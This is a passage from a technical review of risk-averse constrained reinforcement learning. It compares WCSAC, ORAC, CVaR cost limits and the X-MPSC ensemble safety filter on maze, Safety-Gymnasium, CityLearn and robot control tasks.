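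McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested WCSAC in a version of the Guarded Maze with a cost limit of 5. The short route costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it, and the long route always costs 4. When the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit. But with α = 0.05 the limit applies to the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, which is 20 for the short route, so only the long route reaches the goal and meets the limit. WCSAC found the long route in 6 of 10 training runs, and in 3 of 10 when the guard appeared in 10% of episodes. In the failed runs, the policy could end up taking neither route.

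Their remedy, ORAC, trains several critics and uses optimistic estimates to choose actions while it collects data:

optimistic reward = average estimate + β_R × standard deviation between the critics

optimistic cost = average CVaR estimate − β_C × standard deviation between the critics

At each step, ORAC shifts the policy's usual action to raise (optimistic reward − λ × optimistic cost), within a KL limit. It lowers λ for that step if the optimistic cost is below the cost limit. Suppose two critics put the long route's tail cost at 5 and 9. Their average of 7 exceeds the cost limit, but with β_C = 2 the optimistic cost is 7 − 2 × 2 = 3, so the route is worth trying. After a few visits, both critics should settle near the true cost of 4. The optimism affects only data collection, and the final policy still learns by WCSAC's cautious rule.

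ORAC found the long route in all 10 runs with the more frequent guard and in 8 of 10 with the less frequent one. McCarthy and colleagues placed a small bonus along the long route, which helped both methods somewhat.

They also tested both methods after training on two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 10 per episode:

| Task | α | WCSAC, reward | WCSAC, tail cost | ORAC, reward | ORAC, tail cost |
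| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal | 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 34.2 | 8.9 |
| Reach a goal | 0.25 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| Press a button | 0.5 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| Press a button | 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

A Lagrangian method that limits only the average cost earned rewards of 35.1 and 14.6 on the two tasks, but the half of its episodes with the highest costs averaged 25.4 and 29.4. At α = 0.5, WCSAC cut those costs by at least 60% and earned 3 to 4% less reward. ORAC and WCSAC differ on these tasks by less than the variation between training runs, so ORAC has a clear advantage only in the maze, where a good route is hard to find. This version of WCSAC uses an improved method to estimate CVaR. An earlier version exceeded the limit on both tasks, with tail costs of 14.3 and 25.8.

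McCarthy and colleagues' third test used CityLearn, a building simulation with random power cuts. The reward reflects demand on the electricity grid, and the cost measures how far the indoor temperature strays from its target over a month. To prepare for a power cut, the controller has to store energy in a battery:

| Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst 5% (limit 720) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
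| Limit on the average | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

Both cautious methods met the limit after training, but their reward penalties were more than twice as large. ORAC recovered about 15% of the lost reward. During power cuts, it also broke the temperature limit in about 7% fewer hours than WCSAC did. The monthly limit does not specifically protect those hours, because good temperatures in the rest of the month can offset bad ones during a power cut. An engineer who cares most about power cuts should set a separate cost limit for them.

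ORAC does not promise safety during training.

### Some tails can't be controlled without losing the task

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst 10% of episodes for five standard algorithms that limit the average cost. On three navigation tasks, those episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25. One algorithm met the limit with an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

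Stricter limits didn't solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of constraint, including a critic that predicts the tail of the cost distribution, in 38 training runs on two of the tasks. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but on the goal task the cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

This seems to contradict ORAC's results on the same goal task. The limits are equally strict per step (10 for 400 steps and 25 for 1,000), but McCarthy and colleagues used larger time steps and looked at the worst quarter or half of episodes. A policy can do well by that measure and still fail badly in the worst tenth of episodes.

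Results were much better for simulated walking and running robots, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst initial tails, a method adapted from ORAC, simplified versions of it, and ordinary Lagrangian training with a stricter limit on the average cost all brought the tail within the limit without a collapse in return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when the policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. A running robot can do this by staying just below the speed limit, but on the navigation tasks, safe episodes were either rare or achieved little.

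The evidence is preliminary, as the first comparison used one to four training runs per algorithm and task. Each estimate of the tail uses only ten episodes, and tests for rare violations need as many runs as tests for any other rare failure. But the running results suggest trying a stricter average limit first, because it needs no new algorithm.

### Checking each action before it runs

A limit on CVaR tolerates some violations by design. At α = 0.1, a limit of 25 still allows one episode in 100 to cost 250 if the others cost nothing. A safety filter aims to prevent every violation. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, built one called X-MPSC from five learned networks. It works like this:

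1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter looks for a plan of several steps whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. In every network, the predicted state and a margin around it must stay within the safety limits throughout. The plan must also end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the system safe.
3. If the filter finds such a plan, the system carries out its first action.
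4. Otherwise, the system continues with the last valid plan.

In a building, the policy might propose switching off the cooling at 2 pm. If one of the five networks predicts that the rooms will get too hot by 4 pm, the filter picks the nearest setting that keeps the rooms cool enough in all five networks' predictions. The system then stays safe from step to step because it always has an earlier plan that ends in the safe region, where the backup controller can take over.

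Gronauer and colleagues tested the filter, X-MPSC, on a simulated pendulum, cart-pole, robot arm and drone. They first collected 8,000 steps with a safe but poor controller. Over all of training, X-MPSC caused significantly fewer violations than five other safe-learning methods, with a slightly lower final reward than the best of them. Adding a rough physics model with 20% errors in its parameters cut violations by about another factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone. Using more networks also reduced violations, but each added network can reject a good action, so a single bad one can make the controller too cautious.

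The methods rely on different assumptions:

| Method | Aim or guarantee | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MPC-RCE | No predicted violation in the next eight steps, without a formal guarantee | At least one network foresees the danger, and the learned classifier recognises it as unsafe |
| Queeney and Benosman | Average cost within the limit for every permitted reweighting of the dynamics | The real dynamics are among those reweightings, and training finds a policy that meets the limit |
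| WCSAC and ORAC | Average cost of the worst fraction α within the limit after training | The critic estimates the tail correctly, and conditions stay the same |
| X-MPSC | No violation at any step, including during training | A safe backup controller exists, the system starts in its safe region, disturbances are bounded, and the networks' predictions enclose the true path |

In practice, X-MPSC only approximates its conditions. It estimates the safe region from states where it has found a valid plan. The search for a plan usually failed in no more than 2% of steps, but in up to 39% on the robot arm. After enough failures in a row, the filter replaces the strict limits with penalties. The calculations are also slow, so Gronauer and colleagues used networks with at most 20 neurons per layer and limited no more than two state variables.

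The filter can still fail if all the networks share an error, which tended to happen in the robot model that Singh examined. A building in a heat wave could also lack a safe backup. If the rooms overheat even at full cooling, the filter has no safe action to choose.
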